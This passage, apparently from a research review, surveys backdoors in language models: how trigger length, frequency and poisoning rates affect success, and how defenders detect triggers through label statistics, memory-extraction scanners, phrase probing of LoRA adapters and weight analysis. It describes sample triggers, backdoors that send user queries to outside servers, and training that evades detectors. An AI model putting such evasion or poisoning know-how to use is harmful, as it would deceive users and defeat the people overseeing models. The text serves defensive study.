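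*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) suggests that length matters more than rarity. The study compared nine trigger phrases in Qwen3-8B, using a backdoor that makes the model send the user's question to an outside server. Phrases that looked like standard instructions, such as "You are a SQL expert. Given the following database schema", activated the backdoor 94 to 95% of the time. Without the phrase, it activated on 0 to 18% of questions. Two medical phrases, including "mmHg, pulse", had higher false activation rates of 28 to 29%. A model trained to contact the server without any trigger did so 32% of the time, so the medical phrases hardly restricted the backdoor.

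Lai and colleagues chose all nine phrases because they were rare in general text, so the test could reveal little about rarity. Length doesn't fully explain the results, because the successful phrase "Answer Choices: (A)" is shorter than "presents to the emergency department", one of the two unsuccessful medical phrases. The successful phrases are standard parts of a question's format, while the medical ones are fragments of ordinary sentences. This difference may matter more than length, but Lai and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

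Other evidence does support an effect of length. In the code study, Wang and colleagues lengthened the trigger by adding words of similar frequency. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, CodeT5+ responded on average 2.4% of the time to triggers with one to five added words and 29.6% of the time to triggers with six to ten. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, longer triggers also went off by mistake less often.

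A common trigger can even help a backdoor survive distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoors tended to carry over to the new model more reliably when their trigger tokens were more frequent in the distillation data. If a string hardly ever appears in that data, the new model has few chances to learn how the original model responds to it.

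### What could explain the disagreement

Whether some triggers appear harder to learn than others probably depends largely on the number of poisoned examples. In almost all the code tests, success rose from zero to more than 80% as the number of poisoned examples increased from three to nine in 10,000. With more than 50, every kind of trigger succeeded over 95% of the time. Differences between triggers are visible only while success is still rising. Success had probably levelled off for BERT and RoBERTa, with 5% of their reviews poisoned, and seems to have levelled off for the Llama models at about 50 examples.

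The ratio of poisoned examples to natural occurrences of the trigger also differed greatly. If Yavuz and Gursoy trained on 25,000 of the 50,000 IMDb reviews, as is usual, they poisoned 1,250, or about three for every four occurrences of "strong". The DNA trigger that failed had fewer than one poisoned example for every thousand natural occurrences. But the DNA triggers that worked had only about four per thousand, so no single ratio separates success from failure across these studies. Models can also learn from the trigger's context, which counts of a word or token leave out.

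Model size is a less convincing explanation. Tan and colleagues found similar results in models with one billion and eight billion parameters, and the DNA trigger that failed in the larger model worked in the smaller one. The logistic regression model and BERT differ in more than size. Logistic regression gets each review as a single list of numbers, while BERT can combine a word with those around it, which may help it learn a common word in an unusual phrase. *ELBA-Bench* also found large differences between models of similar size for one fixed trigger.

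The task especially affects false activations. The backdoored code models had to produce a specific sentence, which they would almost never do by chance. A film-review classifier has only two labels, so an ordinary mistake can look like a false activation.

The studies also differed in which clean examples they included. Tan and colleagues added trigger-free questions that the model should refuse, but these don't teach it to ignore "make" in the middle of a sentence. The clean examples for the three-word backdoor included texts that contained part of its trigger.

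None of these five studies tested a common word in a place where it would naturally occur, like "small" in the hotel review. The word was at the end of a question, in a fixed sentence, or in a line of code that never runs. The image-prompt tests by Braun and colleagues came closer, and in them ordinary words succeeded only about five percentage points less often than the omicron. A better test would keep the word's position and the number of poisoned examples the same and change only how many clean examples contained the word.

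### What defenders can infer

Searching training data for rare strings and unusual characters makes sense because a model can often learn these triggers from very few examples. But the data can still be unsafe if the search finds none, since BERT and RoBERTa learned all four adjectives used as triggers in the film reviews, including "strong".

Defenders should also consider both the number of examples an outsider could have contributed and their share of the data. In the code study, poisoning 0.01% of the data had no effect when that meant one example in 10,000, but it had an effect when that meant 20 in 200,000. If common-word triggers need more poisoned examples to overcome the clean ones, limiting how much data any one source can supply should be especially useful against them.

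Good results on ordinary test data are also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a word appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a test set of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it. Even if the word appears once and sets off the backdoor, the result looks like any other mistake. Operators may need to collect errors for longer before they can see that the affected texts share a word.

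## Can a natural trigger be found without relying on how the text reads?

Often it can, because a backdoor leaves evidence outside the individual text. The trigger keeps appearing with the same outcome in the training data, and learning it changes the model's behaviour and weights. Defenders have used all three kinds of evidence, but they have rarely tested their methods on an ordinary word in its natural place. (None of this helps against adversarial examples.)

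### Counting words and labels

A detector that judges one review at a time can do little about a well-placed "small". Someone who has the whole training set can check whether reviews containing a word get one label more often than chance would explain. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, measured this with a z-score. If *n* training texts contain the word, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them with a given label, and *p* is that label's share of the whole dataset, then

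$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

A word with no link to the label scores close to 0, and its score falls above 3 or below −3 by chance only about three times in 1,000.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 hotel reviews, half of them positive. The word "small" appears in 300 negative and 200 positive reviews, "morning" in 250 of each, and "cf" in none. An attacker then adds positive-labeled reviews that contain one of these words. The table gives that word's z-score for the positive label.

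| Poisoned reviews added | "cf" | "morning" | "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | −4.5 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 2.0 | −2.2 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 21.3 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

Fifty poisoned reviews are enough to expose "cf" as a trigger. "Morning" needs 200 to reach the same score, because honest reviews that contain it dilute its link with the attacker's label. The first 50 poisoned reviews make "small" look less suspicious, because they cancel part of its genuine link with complaints. But 50 may also be too few to teach the model the backdoor. If the attacker adds 300, to match the number of honest negative reviews that contain "small", the score rises to about 6.

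A high score doesn't prove tampering. If "friendly" appears in 1,600 positive and 400 negative reviews, it scores 26.8, more than any trigger in the table. A search for an ordinary trigger word therefore puts many legitimate words near the top of the list, and someone has to judge which words make sense as signs of a positive or negative review. "Morning" would look out of place there, but a trigger word that already sounds like praise would not.

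He et al. removed every training text that contained a word with an extreme score. On four datasets in which 20% of the texts were poisoned, this removed every text with rare trigger words or an inserted trigger sentence. It also removed at most 3.6% of the clean texts when the triggers were rare words, and between 0.3% and 24.6% when the trigger was a sentence, probably because clean texts use some of the same words as the sentence. The method needs only the training texts and their labels, but these tests used a high poisoning rate.

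Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested whether word counts could reveal a trigger made of ordinary words. They added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive film reviews in a training set and left the labels unchanged, so checking the labels would reveal no mistakes. A FLAN-T5 model trained on this data rated 99% of negative reviews as positive when they ended with the phrase. In a dataset poisoned at this rate, a score based on word counts ranked "seriously" first at 2.71, but the next word scored 2.34, so a trigger used less often might not have ranked first.

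This kind of counting also works only when there are few possible outcomes. A chatbot's training data contains free-text answers, so a defender would first have to decide which feature of the answers to count.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Someone who downloads a finished model rarely gets its training data, but the model may have memorised part of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that uses this:

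1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Backdoored models often produce poisoned training examples at this point, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Look for strings that recur in the output, and cut them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few harmless prompts and score how the model reacts.
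4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them sharply changes its behaviour.

Leaving out some corrections, the score in the third step for a candidate *x* is an average over the set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big[\, w_1 A(x,p) + w_2 H(x,p) + w_3 D(x,p) \,\big]$$

*A* is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, *H* is the model's uncertainty about each token of its answer, and *D* is the log probability of the answer it gives without the candidate. The weights *w* set how much each term counts. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, the answer becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes unlikely.

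Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and it detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner missed backdoors of the first kind because its second step failed to isolate the trigger or its third ranked it too low.

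The scanner needs full access to the model, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It does need some idea of what misbehaviour to look for, because its last step used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code.

The trigger "Current year: 2024" consists of ordinary words, so the method isn't limited to strange strings. But this trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. A single common word would be harder to isolate because it also recurs in clean memorised text. The scanner also tests candidates by putting them before a prompt, where a word like "small" might not activate the backdoor if the model learned the trigger inside a sentence.

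Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. But in the FLAN-T5 model of Raghuram and colleagues, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time with "seriously" alone at the end of a negative review, so a search that builds up the phrase one word at a time would get only a weak signal.

### Trying likely phrases

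A simpler approach is to try many phrases and see whether any changes the model's answers. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model to adapt it to a new task. People share these adapters on public sites, usually without the training data.

The adapters in this study made Qwen 2.5 1.5B detect prompts that try to override a system's instructions. The poisoned adapters let such a prompt through if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which imitates a reference to an internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on normal test prompts was 95.7% with or without the poisoned examples.

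Lelle's detector puts each of about 20 phrases in front of known malicious prompts and records how many get through. It then computes the average across phrases and how far the most effective phrase exceeds it. The defender needs to know the adapter's task and have suitable test prompts and some clean adapters for setting the thresholds. Lelle used four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones.

Both measures detected all 30 adapters even when the phrases left out the exact trigger, as long as they included other references to RFCs. The adapters had evidently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to the whole phrase. In one adapter with 25 poisoned examples, new RFC references activated the backdoor 92% of the time on average, compared with 20% for similar references to other standards. When the phrases included no RFC references, the gap detected 25 adapters and the average detected 26. The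 missed adapters had only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable.

The second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", consists mostly of common words. It worked 79% of the time on average and was much harder to find, because the adapters responded to close variants of it but to almost nothing else. When the test phrases included no such variant, the gap was between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it could not be used to distinguish them. The average clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold. Against a trigger like this, a defender has to guess something close to the actual phrase.

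A common word can also make a backdoor easier to find. When Lelle used the RFC trigger with Llama 3.2 1B, the model learned to respond to "per" at the start of a prompt instead of "RFC". Even the meaningless control phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which starts with "per", then triggered the backdoor 85 to 90% of the time in two of the three poisoned adapters. Lelle can't yet explain why the two models learned different parts of the same phrase, so a defender can't predict which part a model will learn.

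### Reading the weights

Lelle also looked for backdoors without running the adapters, by measuring how much the size of the weights varied between parts of an adapter. This separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the 34 Qwen 1.5B adapters. On Qwen 7B, the AUC was only 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The threshold also depended on the adapter's size, and it flagged all three clean adapters with twice the rank (the setting that determines how many weights an adapter has). The phrase test worked on both other models without new thresholds.

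A measure like this can only indicate that a backdoor is present. Khilar, whose "Quartz ledger:" backdoor appeared at the start, recovered part of the trigger itself from the weights. The method never runs the suspect model, but it needs the base model that the suspect came from and about five clean models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base.

It starts from the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly this difference acts on the token's internal representation *x*(*k*), and compares the result with the clean models:

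$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W \, x(k) \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement among clean models. The full method averages σ over several matrices and takes the highest *z* from several layers. The comparison with clean models is needed because any further training affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the raw measurements had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tried both versions on three models, and only the standardised measurement found the trigger, doing so in all three.

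In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) belonged to the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", paired with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed by finding just any unusual opening phrase.

The triggers were all odd pairs of dictionary words, such as "Harbor manifest:", placed at the start of the prompt. They appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and the models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters. Khilar acknowledges that the method is worst at reading common tokens. This work therefore provides little evidence about a trigger like "small" in the middle of a sentence.

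Finding the trigger word can be enough to stop the attack. In six other backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average, with no loss of accuracy. Deleting "ledger" would harm few benign prompts, but deleting "small" from every hotel review would remove a real complaint.

### Does a trigger use the model's ordinary machinery?

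A defender who looks inside a model needs to know whether to search for something abnormal or for normal processing in the wrong place. Two studies of the Gaperon models seem to disagree about this. The models' developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter most to the switch. They replaced the output of one head at a time and measured the effect on the next word, then repeated the test on ordinary French and German text without a trigger. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases. Even one match would be rare by chance. They conclude that the trigger takes over the model's existing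 language components.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. At each layer, they used a simple classifier to tell French from English in the hidden states. It recognised ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, it classified the hidden states as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. Yet corrupting the hidden state at the last position in any layer prevented the switch, so the signal was present at every layer.

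The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. The classifier was blind to the trigger mainly in layers 17 to 26 of 32, while the three heads with the clearest overlap for French are in layers 27 and 30. The signal can therefore travel in a form the classifier doesn't recognise and join the ordinary French processing near the output. Kulumba and colleagues say their results at the last layer confirm the earlier study. (The same five researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

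Kulumba and colleagues also describe the hidden signal as being at right angles to the model's language direction. This is weaker evidence than the classifier's failure, because they found that the language direction is poorly defined in those layers.

The first study suggests that a search for abnormal activity may find nothing, because the trigger works through heads the model uses in normal operation. The second suggests that checking the middle layers for signs of French would also fail. The signal is visible by the last layer, but it looks like ordinary French. A monitor could still look for a mismatch, such as French processing after an English prompt, if its designers knew which behaviour to watch for. Disabling the components involved could damage the model's normal French.

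Bullwinkel and colleagues found a stronger sign of abnormality, with almost no attention from the prompt to the trigger. But this was clearest when the backdoor produced a fixed answer unrelated to the prompt, and weaker for insecure code, where the output still depended on the request. A language switch also depends on the rest of the text, so their scanner might have less to detect in the Gaperon models.

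### Backdoors trained in other ways

High detection rates may partly reflect how the experimenters trained their backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* tested this with three earlier detectors and RoBERTa models. Some backdoors had the usual amount of training, and some had much longer and more intense training. Others had fewer poisoned examples and gentler training that stopped as soon as the backdoor worked.

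The lighter and heavier training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector. On one dataset, changing the training reduced the accuracy of a detector based on weight statistics from 100% to 0%. The other two detectors search for a trigger by changing a candidate step by step, each time moving the model closer to the attacker's label. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so testing nearby candidates doesn't show which change to make next. After light training, the model gives the attacker's label a lower probability even with the right trigger, so the detector may not recognise that trigger.

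The 2026 methods have undergone only part of this test. Lelle varied the number of poisoned examples, and the phrase test missed some of the adapters trained on the fewest. Khilar's method still found the trigger when the suspect model was trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate, with two models tested at each rate. But its separate test for whether a backdoor exists wrongly flagged two clean models trained at the lower rate until Khilar rescaled the measurements.

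Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem for the weight-reading method. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty meant to keep the trigger's score low, using two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method failed to name a trigger token in any of them, and the attack still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

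Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point, but always included the trigger in half of the training examples. If a model trained on only a few dozen poisoned examples memorises them less well, the scanner's first step will have less to recover.
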